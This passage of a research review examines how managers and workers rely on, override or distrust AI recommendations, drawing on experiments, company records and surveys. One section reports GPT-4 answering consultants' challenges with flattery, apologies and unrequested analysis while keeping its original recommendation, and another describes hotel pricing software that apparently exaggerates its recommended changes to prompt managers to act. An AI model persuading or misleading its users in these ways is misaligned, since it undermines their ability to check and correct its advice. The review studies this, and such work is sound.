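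All three versions report that adding a rationale did not improve on the recommendation alone, so this is the most secure result. It is less certain whether a recommendation with a rationale is better than no AI at all, because that finding changed between 2025 and 2026. Another limitation is that the standard is expert opinion about young ventures, and nobody yet knows which of them will succeed.

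### Wrong rejections

The rationales led screeners to pass fewer weak entries but reject substantially more of the entries that the experts thought should advance.

Suppose the AI recommends rejecting 100 entries, of which 60 are weak and 40 are good. Screeners who see only the recommendations reject 45 weak entries and 15 good ones. They keep the other 25 good entries, so they make 70 correct decisions. Screeners who also see rationales reject 46 weak entries and 19 good ones and keep 21 good ones, so they make 67 correct decisions. Agreement with the AI rises by 5 points, close to the actual increase for such entries, while the number of correct decisions falls by 3. The split between weak and good entries is invented, but it shows how a small rise in agreement can be harmful.

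At this stage of a competition, wrongly rejecting an entry usually does more harm than wrongly passing one, because judges will look again only at the entries that pass. A team that screens payments for fraud might prefer wrong rejections to wrong passes, and so welcome an AI that makes its staff more cautious.

MIT Solve normally reduces the risk by having two people screen each entry independently and discuss it if they disagree. If each wrongly rejects 30% of good entries and their mistakes are unrelated, both will reject only 9% of good entries. The second reviewer is a weaker safeguard if both read the same persuasive AI rationale before deciding, because they will tend to make the same mistakes and the share could come much closer to 30%.

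In follow-up interviews, several screeners asked to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation. The researchers also propose that a system could show reasons both for and against an entry, or indicate when its recommendation is uncertain. The experiment tested none of these ideas, and the laboratory evidence for two-sided arguments comes from groups of only 25 people.

### Loan officers who saw the algorithm's signals

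Explanations had a better effect in an experiment with loan officers, published in *Management Science* as *The Power of Disagreement*. According to Tian Lu of Arizona State University, who discusses the study in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, the experiment varied whether officers could see the key signals behind a recommendation. The article introduces it as a study in which officers did better when encouraged to evaluate an algorithm's recommendations critically, but the experiment is only indirect evidence about such encouragement.

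The algorithm was already very accurate, so officers usually did best to follow it. Lu attributes the improvement to a fairly small number of cases in which officers noticed that the algorithm's rating seemed to conflict with its main signals. For example, it might rate an applicant as high risk when the main signals were a steady income and a record of repaying on time. An officer can notice this only if shown the signals as well as the rating, and then has a specific reason to re-examine the application.

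Officers who saw the signals were better at choosing when to override the algorithm but did not override it much more often, so a bank that monitored only its override rate would have missed most of the improvement.

Simply telling staff to disagree more could backfire. Lu found that officers made worse decisions when they disagreed too much, and an instruction to be critical doesn't identify which recommendations to doubt.

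Lu uses "fairness" to mean a better balance between the errors of approving someone who later defaults and rejecting someone who would have repaid. Officers wrongly rejected fewer applicants without approving significantly more risky loans. This benefits applicants who would have repaid, but it doesn't by itself show that officers treated men and women, or different ethnic groups, more equally. Wrong rejections are also harder to count than defaults, because a lender normally never learns whether someone it rejected would have repaid.

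A related experiment, *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025), does report on equal treatment. Lu and Zhang worked with a large Asian microloan company and varied how much information evaluators had about applicants and whether they saw machine-generated explanations. When evaluators had both a lot of information and the explanations, their predictions were significantly more accurate and less gender-biased. Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators reconsider their first impressions and notice connections in the data that they had missed.

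Evaluators may therefore need other information to check an explanation against. If a model's explanation refers to irregular income, an evaluator with the applicant's full record can check whether the income is irregular, while one with a short summary has to rely on the model.

### Heatmaps for inspectors and radiologists

The clearest gains from explanations come from visual inspection. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran one experiment in which electronics factory workers checked images of products for defects, and another in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Some participants received only the AI's assessment, while others also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that contributed most to it.

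| | Factory workers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 9,600 | 5,650 |
| Improvement with heatmaps (percentage points) | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| 95% confidence interval | 3.3 to 12.0 | 1.1 to 8.3 |

These experiments compared the same AI with and without heatmaps, so the gains are due to the explanation. The gains are much larger than the average Haag found in the pooled experiments, which was about 1 point on a typical task. The AI systems are older than current ones, but how people used the heatmaps probably depends more on the task than on the model.

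When a heatmap highlights a corner of a circuit board, an inspector can look there and see within seconds whether the mark is a scratch or a speck of dust, without understanding the model. The coloured path in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues worked in much the same way. But when the rationale for rejecting a health venture is that its quality is too low, the screener has no specific place to look.

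Explanations of an AI's medical advice don't always help. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions and paid them for good ones. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. They apparently made the students more willing to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

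Even so, these explanations would improve diagnoses overall if the AI were right more than about 52% of the time. With an AI that is right in 90% of cases, the average gain would be 0.9 × 4.3 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about 3.4 points. But the patients whom the AI misdiagnosed would be worse off, and they are the ones who most need a human check.

### Why explanations raised following in one organisation and lowered it in another

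Tapestry's allocators followed a model less when they could understand it, while MIT Solve's screeners followed an AI more when its recommendations came with reasons. The two experiments differed in almost everything that might affect reliance.

| | Tapestry | MIT Solve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A simple formula, compared with a different and more complex model | The same language model, with or without a rationale |
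| What people learned | How the model calculates every recommendation | An argument for one particular recommendation |
| Task | Choosing a quantity | Passing or rejecting an entry |
| Feedback | Later sales and stockouts | No clear correct answer, even later |
| Users | Staff who allocate stock as their job | Staff, outside reviewers and students |

The most important difference is probably the kind of explanation. A formula shows how the model calculates its number, so an allocator who finds the number odd can see which part of the formula is responsible, but the formula gives no reasons to accept the result. A written rationale gives reasons for the model's conclusion, so a screener who doubts the conclusion finds an answer already there.

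The bread-shop experiment gives this account some support, because only people who learned both how the AI calculated its orders and why it recommended them followed it significantly less. It held the model, the task and the payment constant, unlike the comparison between Tapestry and MIT Solve.

The task also matters. In the MIT Solve experiment, screeners had the same AI and time limit for every criterion, but rationales increased agreement only on rejections that depended on judgment. Allocators are likely to react differently to a formula for shoe sales, because they know, or believe they know, what drives sales in their shops. They can also change a quantity by a few units, which feels less like defying the system than overturning a rejection does.

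Feedback might explain why allocators were so ready to intervene. They can see what sold after each decision, and a shop that runs out of a product is a visible failure. But sales vary for many reasons, so an allocator could remember the overrides that turned out well and overestimate how much overriding helps, much as bread-shop participants may have judged a good AI by the days it performed badly. By contrast, a screener who rejects a promising venture rarely finds out, so has little reason to become more confident or more cautious.

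Expertise alone does not seem to explain the difference. The allocators are specialists and most of the screeners were not, but MIT Solve's experts responded to rationales for rejection much as the students did. The allocators may differ because they make the decision regularly, or because they know things about particular shops that aren't in the data. MIT Solve's experts had general knowledge of how to evaluate ventures, but they were seeing each entry for the first time and had only the application to go on.

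This contrast does not apply to the loan officers and factory inspectors, because explanations improved their decisions without depending on a general shift towards or away from the AI. Both groups could check the explanation against other evidence, such as an applicant's record or a spot on a circuit board. MIT Solve's screeners could in principle have checked the rationales against the application, but they had two and a half minutes and up to five rationales to read. An experiment that gave some screeners ten minutes, or replaced each rationale with a link to the relevant passage of the application, would show whether they ignored the evidence because the rationales persuaded them or because they ran out of time.

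## Override records, case studies and surveys of systems in use

When staff can override a system, their company can store each recommendation with the decision that followed. These records cover practising managers over months or years, making decisions that affect their own products and pay. But the records seldom show what a manager would have done without the recommendation, so researchers have to find a comparison group or persuade the company to create one.

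### Zara's clearance prices

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied how managers at the fashion retailer Zara used software that forecasts demand and recommends the clearance prices likely to earn the most revenue. Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season, during which prices can only fall. Each week, one manager per country, helped by a small committee, decides how far to mark down each price category, such as all the women's basic tops that now cost €14.95.

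In a 2008 pilot in two countries, Zara's pricing software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara paid its managers in proportion to revenue, so it expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily, but they often didn't. In the 2010 winter sale, managers set the recommended price 61.0% of the time in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% of the time where a franchise company ran them. Franchise managers went below the recommended price in 38.5% of cases and above it in 15.1%.

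Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca trace many of these overrides to the rule that managers had used before they had the software. Each week, managers received a report that predicted when a category's stock would run out, calculated by dividing the remaining stock by the current sales rate. If that date fell after the end of the sale, they cut the price. They also cut prices to merge two categories, which left them with fewer prices to set. They usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

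This rule can lose money. Suppose a shop has 100 jackets at €40, sells 15 a week and has four weeks left. The stock would last almost seven weeks, so a manager following the old rule would cut the price. If a price of €20 would clear all the jackets, the shop earns €2,000. If it keeps the price at €40 and still sells 15 a week, it sells 60 jackets and earns €2,400, with 40 left over. The software would recommend keeping the price at €40, which a manager used to the old rule would see as a failure to clear the stock.

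The records fit this account. For each additional week that the stock was expected to last, managers were about one percentage point more likely to override the software, and their prices were further from the recommended ones. The software still displayed the old stock figures prominently. Zara's managers seem to have overridden it largely out of habit, whereas the demand planners who worked with an "AI" forecast reacted to poor forecasts. The study did not examine whether the managers had also lost confidence after seeing errors.

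Workload affected the two groups of managers differently. For each additional price category in a product group, managers of Zara's own countries became 2.6 points more likely to override. Franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely to, though the evidence for this is weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the managers of Zara's own countries, who worked side by side at headquarters in Spain, felt they needed to prove themselves when the work became harder.

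The percentages overstate the software's influence on prices. Managers sometimes had the same price in mind already. Also, at least half of the recommendations were to leave the price alone, so a manager who did nothing that week would often count as having followed the software.

### Showing managers what the software maximises

Zara then changed the screen twice. In the summer sale of 2011 it added the measure that the software was maximising, which was clearance revenue as a percentage of what the starting stock would have brought in at regular prices. A year later it added, for comparison, the same manager's figure for the same product group and week of the previous year.

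The first change showed managers the software's objective, and the second helped them judge their own performance against it. Neither explained how the software calculated a price or why it recommended a particular one.

Zara introduced each change in all countries at the same time, leaving no randomly chosen group without it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca so used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. Suppose the share of recommendations followed rises from 46% to 58% among franchise managers and from 61% to 63% among the others. The estimated effect is 12 − 2 = 10 percentage points. Subtracting the second group's change removes the effect of anything that moved both groups equally, such as a better forecast or an unusually warm winter.

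By this method, the first change had no significant effect. The second raised the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed by about 9.5 percentage points, close to the level among managers in Zara's own countries. Managers seem to have responded to a number only once they had something to compare it with.

The design assumes that the two groups would have changed equally if the screen had stayed the same, which nobody can verify. The comparison group also saw the new screen, but Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca chose it because its managers had helped develop the screen and franchise managers had not. The 9.5 points are therefore the extra effect on franchise managers, and the total effect could be larger if the comparison group responded too.

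Adherence to the software's recommendations rose by 15.3 points after the second change among the franchise managers who had followed them least, and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed them most. Some of this pattern may be chance rather than evidence that the reference point helped the most sceptical managers, because a manager with an unusually high or low rate in one period tends to be nearer the average in the next. Among the franchise managers with the highest rates, adherence also fell after the first change, by 16 points, although the average did not change.

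Revenue and the share of recommendations that managers followed both rose between the winter sales of 2010 and 2013. Other changes at the company over those three years could have caused the rise in revenue, so the 2008 pilot is still the best evidence that following the software's recommendations increased revenue.

### Overrides at car-parts retailers

To find out whether overrides help, a company has to compare results with and without them. Kesavan and Kushwaha did this in a field experiment at a car parts retailer (*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, 2020). They varied whether merchants, the managers who choose the retailer's products, could override a data-driven tool. Overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions.

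The average conceals that the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones. A new part has a short sales history, and its past sales understate future ones if more of the cars that need it are reaching the age at which the part fails. A merchant who knows the car market can allow for this, but can add little when a part has sold steadily for ten years.

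Choi, Forker and colleagues later studied stocking decisions at a car-parts retailer and described the results in *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* (FM Magazine). The retailer supplies nearly half a million parts, but an average shop can hold about 25,000. A statistical model recommends which ones to stock, and a handful of managers can override it. They overrode about 48% of recommendations in the product category studied.

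The article calls 53% of all decisions right. In another 38%, managers overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10% they left a recommendation alone that they could perhaps have improved. If each decision was simply whether to stock a part, these figures imply the following split, which adds up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding:

| Share of all decisions | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
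|---|---|---|
| Manager followed it | 43% | 10% |
| Manager overrode it | 38% | 10% |

On this reading, the managers overrode half of the wrong recommendations and almost half of the right ones, so they chose which to override hardly better than at random. Only about a fifth of their overrides were productive. If they had always followed the model, about 80% of their decisions would have been right.

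This assessment is much less favourable than the article's, which emphasises the value of managers' judgment. The two are compatible because the article is mainly about particular kinds of product. Overrides improved stocking decisions for new products and those with volatile demand, where past sales are a poor guide. However, managers did not concentrate their overrides on such products. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise a rate of 48% only to about 50%, and about 6% higher for parts with volatile demand. This retailer could probably gain by limiting overrides to new products and those with volatile demand.

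Some of the harmful overrides had little to do with how well managers understood the model. The retailer supplied both its own shops and independent ones, whose owners were more careful with cash and saw the model as a way to sell them more stock. Managers overrode the model equally often for both, but their overrides removed a recommended part 7% of the time for the company's shops and 37% of the time for independent ones. The removed parts would often have sold. If managers already believed the recommendation and were giving in to a shop owner, an explanation of the model would not have changed this, though it might have helped if they could have used it to convince the owner.

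### Blocking managers' price changes at Zalando

At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, the algorithm's price stands unless a manager changes it, which is the opposite of Zara's default. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) report in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* that managers' changes covered about 7% of daily prices but 15% of revenue, so managers tended to change the prices of products that sold well. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Zalando.

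Category managers, each responsible for an area such as men's outdoor sportswear, propose these changes. They often know about a trend before it appears in the sales data. Unlike the algorithm, they can only lower a price and must propose the same discount in every country.

Huelden and colleagues let managers propose changes to the algorithm's prices as usual, then blocked some of those changes. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of an override by comparing products whose proposed changes were allowed with those whose changes were blocked.

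| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 32,000, in 12 countries | 650,000, in 8 countries |
| Overrides that could be blocked | Only those predicted to do badly | All |
| Effect of blocking on profit | Significant rise | No significant change |

The company predicted how well an override would do by comparing the profit margin it expected at the manager's price with the margin it expected at the algorithm's price. In the first experiment, the overrides predicted to do worst did the most harm. In the second, blocking every override lowered revenue, and overrides predicted to do well raised profit. Blocking those predicted to do poorly again increased profit, but this time the increase could have been due to chance.

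Zalando could therefore keep the managers' good overrides and stop many of the bad ones without teaching anyone how the algorithm works. Software would then be checking the people who oversee it. The filter was useful on average in the experiments, but it relies on the company's own forecasts. If a manager spots a new trend that the forecast has missed, the price they propose may look unprofitable, and the filter could stop a valuable override.

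Zalando's managers had to act to override the algorithm, and they did so far less often than managers at Zara or the parts retailer. The companies differ in many other ways, but the default probably accounts for part of the gap, because busy managers leave most things as they are.

### Hotel managers and exaggerated advice

A manager's reluctance to act can also affect the advice. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2022), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed almost six million daily room-price records from nine hotels, most of them in holiday resorts. The hotels were family businesses with about 50 rooms each, and they paid an outside company for software that recommended a price for each room and arrival date.

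Managers could accept recommendations with one click, but had to go through several screens to enter a different price. They changed the price of a given room and date about once a month, while the recommendation changed about four times as often. When they did change a price, they copied the recommendation exactly 84% of the time, and 95% of the time if the recommendation had moved by more than 10% of the current price.

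An override rate would be misleading for the hotels. On most days the recommended price did not take effect, but usually because the manager had left the old price in place, perhaps without looking at the recommendation. This inaction would count as rejecting the software's recommendation, whereas at Zara inaction often counted as following it.

Garcia and colleagues argue that this inaction gives the software company a reason to exaggerate. The company advertises its customers' revenue gains, so it wants prices to change quickly, and the time this takes is the manager's rather than its own. A manager is more likely to attend to a large recommended change than a small one. The company can therefore speed up price changes by recommending larger ones than needed, as long as the gain from faster updates outweighs the loss from less accurate prices.

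Garcia and colleagues estimate that the software exaggerated price changes by a factor of 1.2 across all nine hotels, with estimates for individual hotels ranging from 1.05 to 1.5. At a factor of 1.2, if the best price for a room rose from €100 to €110, the software would recommend €112. A manager who clicked "accept" would charge €2 too much, which is still better than leaving the price €10 too low.

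The managers seem to have expected the recommendations to be exaggerated. When they typed in their own price, a 10% change in the recommendation went with a change of about 7.2% in theirs, though managers who gave the software too little weight would behave the same way. Garcia and colleagues inferred the amount of exaggeration from prices, using a model that assumes the software company exaggerates deliberately and managers correctly anticipate it. If managers were instead giving the software too little weight, the true amount of exaggeration would be lower.

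They also used the model to estimate that losses from wrong prices would fall by 8% to 35% if the software set all the prices. About 80% of that gain would come from changing prices more often, 10% from removing the exaggeration, and 10% from sparing managers the work of processing information. For these hotels, then, a faster way to change prices would help much more than a better explanation of them.

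Full automation would lose whatever the manager knows about local demand. According to the model, managers could get very precise information about the right price but rarely took the time. A small hotel might do better with Zalando's arrangement, in which the software's price applies by default and the manager overrides it for the few dates when they know of something unusual, such as a large wedding in the village.

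### Radiologists with opaque tools

Price records show how often people override a system but show little about how they interpret its output. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied this in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* by observing radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The departments used AI tools to look for breast and lung cancer and to estimate children's ages from their bones.

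The tools' results often differed from the radiologist's first opinion and came without explanations. Radiologists could not tell whether the tool had detected something or made an error, so the disagreement left them less certain than before. Radiologists in only one of the three departments regularly used the tool's results in their final judgment. They had developed ways of questioning a result, by working out what in the image might have produced it and comparing that with what they knew. This takes time, and radiologists in the other two departments did not do it and made little use of the results.

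The study describes practices with older tools and does not measure whether the more engaged department made better diagnoses. In a later experiment, heatmaps made radiologists more accurate, which suggests that some of the difficulty arose because the older tools did not give reasons for their results. A heatmap gives radiologists a starting point for questioning a result, which one department in the study had to learn to do without such help.

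### Consultants who challenged a language model

A language model gives reasons whenever someone asks, which ought to make such questioning easy. Randazzo and colleagues (2026) examined what happened when consultants questioned one. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the study followed 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group as they used OpenAI's GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers recorded all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive techniques in the replies.

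When consultants asked for justification or pointed out a problem, the model often defended its original recommendation. Its first replies added statistics and other supporting material. If a consultant persisted, the replies contained apologies, compliments and assurances of effort but reached the same conclusion. With further questioning, they mixed a wider range of arguments, claims to credibility and friendly language. A reply might include "You are correct in your assessment" and still recommend the same brand.

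MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model produced large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had requested. Each time a consultant challenges the model, there is therefore more to check. According to the theory tested in the maze experiments, people accept wrong answers more readily when checking them takes a lot of effort.

A consultant who treats each new argument as independent evidence will become more confident, even though all the arguments come from the same model, which could probably have produced equally fluent arguments for a different brand.

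The study shows what the model wrote, but it is weaker evidence of how the model's replies affected the consultants' decisions. Showing such an effect would require a comparison group, such as consultants whose challenges received only neutral replies. Downes, a writer on educational technology, doubts whether the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, a model that kept defending its recommendation was not necessarily failing to correct an error. He also notes that the model was the 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may respond to challenges differently.

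Accounts of the study differ on the number of consultants, with 244 in Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) and 72 elsewhere. Both figures could be right if 244 used the model and only 72 of them challenged its output. Then about seven in ten never challenged it, which might be a larger problem for an employer than the model's replies to those who did.

Kate Kellogg, one of the researchers, also worked on the allocation experiment at Tapestry, where staff could examine a formula but not argue with it. For language models, she and her colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral answers, and having a second AI system criticise the first one's answers. Checking facts outside the chat has some support from the experiments in which people who could open sources followed fewer wrong answers. A second AI could raise objections the consultant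 had not thought of, but systems trained on similar data may make the same errors.

### Trusting AI above one's own judgment

Surveys reach many more managers than case studies can. The Charter survey that found high trust in AI among executives took place in August 2026 and covered only office workers who used AI at work, at companies with at least 100 employees. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, gives the full results by rank, including managers below executive level:

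| Rank | Respondents | Trust AI more than their own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | 503 | 32.8% |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8% |
| Employees who manage nobody | 2,952 | 16.3% |

Headlines focused on executives, but managers gave this answer about as often. The figure for executives comes from 503 people, so its margin of error would be about four points even if they were a random sample. The difference between executives and managers is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the gap between these two groups and other employees is far too large to be chance.

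*Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports that 81% of executives say they always or usually check the facts in AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. Yet executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted. Brian Elliott of Charter thinks executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake.

Executives who use AI output they doubt may be showing strong automation bias, or they may be acting sensibly, for instance if they need a rough figure for an internal discussion and will replace it later. The survey answer doesn't distinguish these cases.

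Elliott offers another explanation for the difference between ranks. Language models are good at summaries and general answers, which are much of what a senior leader needs. Other employees deal with details, where the models' gaps are easier to see. If so, both groups could be judging the AI correctly for their own work. The executives' judgment would become a problem when they apply it to a specialist's question, as in Elliott's example of a finance chief who uses ChatGPT to quiz a marketing chief about a campaign she has worked on for weeks.

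Familiarity may also contribute. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) found from Gallup surveys of American employees that a little over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently by early 2026, about twice the share among non-managers. Charter surveyed only people who already used AI, which removes part of this difference, but the executives in its survey may still have used AI more often than the other respondents. Frequent use could raise trust, or people who trust AI could use it more.

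As Peck points out, the survey did not measure whether executives follow AI advice when they make important decisions. Zara's managers might well have said in a survey that they trusted the pricing software, but its records would still show that franchise managers departed from it more than half the time. A survey also cannot show whether people who trust AI above their own judgment are mistaken. The loan specialists in the experiment with simplified risk scores would have made better decisions if more of them had trusted the AI above their own judgment.

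The wording of the question also has a large effect. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a survey by Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing résumés. In that survey, 97% of more than 1,000 American workers said they rely first on human judgment, which included the judgment of colleagues and managers as well as their own. A person can consult a colleague first and still side with the AI when the two disagree, so the same employee could answer both surveys truthfully and be in Resume Now's 97% and Charter's 16%.

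Survey questions about specific pieces of work come closer to measuring reliance. Epoch AI, a research group, asked workers what they did with the AI output from their tasks. They reported using 66% of it unchanged or with minor edits, and substantially reworking or redoing 5%. These figures are self-reported, and most of the output was probably not a recommendation about a decision. A worker may leave a text unchanged because it is good or because they have not read it closely, and an employer would have to check a sample of the work to find out which.

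## Experiments in which others can see whether AI was used

Employers can see who overrode an AI from the same records that researchers use to count overrides, so a manager deciding whether to follow an AI may also be thinking about how a superior will react. This pressure made people follow an AI too much in one experiment and too little in another. Managers, in turn, usually lose some trust in employees who admit to using AI to produce their work.

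### Lower bonuses for overriding the AI

ResponseSource's *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice* summarises a laboratory experiment by Nikpayam, Kremer and de Véricourt on how managers reward people who override an AI. Participants acting as decision-makers received an AI recommendation and could follow it or use their own judgment. Participants acting as managers then paid them a bonus. Some managers could see all of the AI's recommendations, and others only one or none.

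Managers paid smaller bonuses to decision-makers who departed from the AI, even when the decision-maker's own knowledge justified the departure and the outcome was better. Decision-makers then followed the AI when they knew better, and their decisions got worse. The paper, *Managerial Blame and Defensive Adherence* (2026), is still under revision for a journal, according to Frankfurt School's staff page *Mirko Kremer*. The press release gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the bonus cut, so the experiment is better evidence that pressure to follow the AI exists than of how strong it is.

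According to *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, a commentary on the study, managers were especially likely to penalise an override that ended badly. Even a penalty limited to such cases can make following the AI the safer choice. Suppose a decision-maker has private information, and following the AI would succeed 60% of the time while overriding it would succeed 70% of the time. The manager pays $10 after any success, $5 after a failure if the decision-maker followed the AI, and nothing after a failed override. The decision-maker then earns $8 on average by following the AI (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5) and $7 by overriding it, so they follow it even though overriding would be better for the firm.

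Perhaps managers pay less for a successful override because they lack the decision-maker's private information and so can't tell a well-founded override from a lucky one. The researchers recommend giving managers better ways to assess the reasons for an override. For example, a firm could ask staff to write down what they know that the AI doesn't, before anyone learns the outcome.

The same pressure can exist when no manager sets bonuses. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who chooses between a safe and a risky option, such as refusing or granting a loan. The person suffers an extra loss if they take the risky option against the AI's advice and it goes badly. Such a loan officer would refuse too many of the applicants the AI advises against. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest making the recommendations less cautious,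 and giving none when the algorithm is least certain which decision is right.

### Less reliance when an evaluator could see it

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) found pressure in the opposite direction. Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to categorise images for $10. All had experience with tasks such as data annotation. An HR specialist would score their work, and about 30% of them would be invited to repeat the job for $20.

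Each worker looked at 50 blurred images and chose one of 16 categories for each, such as "dog" or "truck". An AI then gave its answer, and if it differed from the worker's, the worker could keep the first answer or switch. Everyone knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

Almog told one group that the HR specialist would see only their final accuracy, and told the others that the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI. All participants knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same kind of AI assistance.

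| | Reliance hidden from the evaluator | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed to match the AI, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Answers changed to match the AI, when it disagreed with the worker | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who were more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible made, on average, about two fewer switches over the 50 images and gave between one and two fewer correct answers. The loss was small, but workers accepted it even though the evaluator could see their accuracy and had been told to reward it. Even workers whose reliance was hidden used the AI too little on average, since always adopting its answer would have made them right about 85% of the time.

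Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate and so did not make up the loss. Being observed also seems to have made workers reject good and bad recommendations alike, rather than mainly wrong ones. Almog tested this by randomly reversing 14% of the switches in the group with hidden reliance. This reduced that group's gain from the AI from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the actual gain in the groups with visible reliance (20.3).

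### What the workers feared

Almog expected workers to worry less if the evaluator already thought well of them. One of the two groups whose reliance on the AI was visible therefore learned that the HR specialist had been told every candidate had a strong record on Upwork. This made no difference to their reliance or accuracy. Several workers said afterwards that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

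After the task, workers chose one of three compliments for the public feedback on their Upwork profile: that they worked hard, were skilled, or had confidence in their own judgment. In the group whose reliance on the AI was hidden, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% in the other groups, who expected the feedback to show whether they had used the AI more or less than average. Almog concludes that workers fear heavy reliance on AI will make them look unsure of their own judgment.

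The evidence for this fear is weaker than the evidence that visibility reduces reliance. Almog reminded workers in the visible groups that heavy reliance might concern future employers and that the compliment could help address this, which may have steered them towards choosing confidence. Hard work was still the most popular choice, at 48.7%.

Workers' belief that evaluators would penalise reliance on AI was consistent with how they judged each other. Almog asked 93 returning workers to score 20 profiles that showed another worker's accuracy and AI reliance. They were more likely to be paired with someone they had scored highly, and their pay depended partly on how many correct answers that colleague gave in the second job. They raised a score by about 1 point for each percentage point of accuracy, but lowered it by 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance. Three switches to the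 AI's answer therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

Almog's model shows how such a penalty would distort decisions. The AI is right 85% of the time overall, so a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to its answer whenever they are less than 85% sure of their own. If they expect each switch to bring a penalty worth 0.36 of a correct answer, they should switch only when they are less than 0.85 − 0.36 = 49% sure. A worker who is 70% sure would then keep their own answer, although the AI's is more likely to be right. This calculation is simplified, because the AI is right less often on the images where a worker disagrees with it.

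The fear may also not depend on money or a future job. In a companion experiment by Almog, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), online participants did a similar task and earned a bonus only for accuracy. All had to join a short video call with a researcher at the end. Concern about how they would be perceived again made them use the AI's recommendations less, which lowered their chance of earning the bonus.

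### Why visibility had opposite effects

The two experiments used different tasks and participants, but they also differed in what the evaluator could see and what it seemed to reveal.

| | Nikpayam and colleagues | Almog |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | A manager who sets a bonus | An HR specialist whose scores affect rehiring |
| What the evaluator could see | The AI's recommendation and the person's decision, in some conditions | Total accuracy and how often the worker switched to the AI's answer |
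| Behaviour that looked bad | Ignoring the AI | Giving up one's own answer |
| Likely inference | This person is to blame for the result | This person lacks confidence in their own judgment |
| Effect | More following | Less following |

When a manager reviews who was responsible for a particular decision, someone who followed the AI can put part of the blame on the AI. But an evaluator choosing whom to rehire wants to know what each person adds, and someone who nearly always agrees with the AI may seem to add little.

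It probably also mattered that Almog's workers had to answer before they saw the recommendation, because this left a record of every switch. A manager who sees the recommendation first can agree with it without revealing a change of mind. Asking people to commit to an answer first can help them resist wrong advice, but it may therefore also discourage them from accepting good advice if someone is watching.

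Economic theory can explain the second kind of pressure without assuming that anyone is irrational. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024), workers forecast using an algorithm's signal and their own private information. Low-skill workers would forecast best by following the algorithm, but they sometimes override it because others judge their ability by whether they follow it. If skilled workers override more often because they know more, an unskilled worker can look skilled by overriding too. A later version of *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) cites a related theory by Dai and Singh, in which experts avoid informative diagnostic tools to protect their reputation.

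This theory only partly fits Almog's main result. Making AI use visible to others reduced workers' reliance on it about equally across levels of education and of experience on the platform. However, neither education nor experience directly measures skill at the task.

Many managers face both kinds of pressure. A loan officer may have to explain any default that the AI predicted, and also show at a yearly review that they do more than approve whatever the AI approves. They could meet both demands by overriding the AI on small loans and following it on large ones, even if their private information is most valuable for large loans.

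Evidence from courts also suggests that being observed affects how people use algorithmic recommendations, but it does not show whether they follow them more or less. Almog cites work by Angelova and colleagues in which judges changed how they used the recommendations when they faced more public scrutiny. The scrutiny was closely tied to the timing of re-election, so the judges' incentives changed along with their visibility.

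### Trust in people who disclose their use of AI

Managers who read a report or proposal have to decide how far to trust the colleague who submitted it, which is a separate question from how far to trust the AI. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments, and in all of them people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than those who did not. They included supervisors, subordinates, professors and analysts, and their tasks ranged from communication to data analysis and art. Investment funds that disclosed their use of AI also lost trust.

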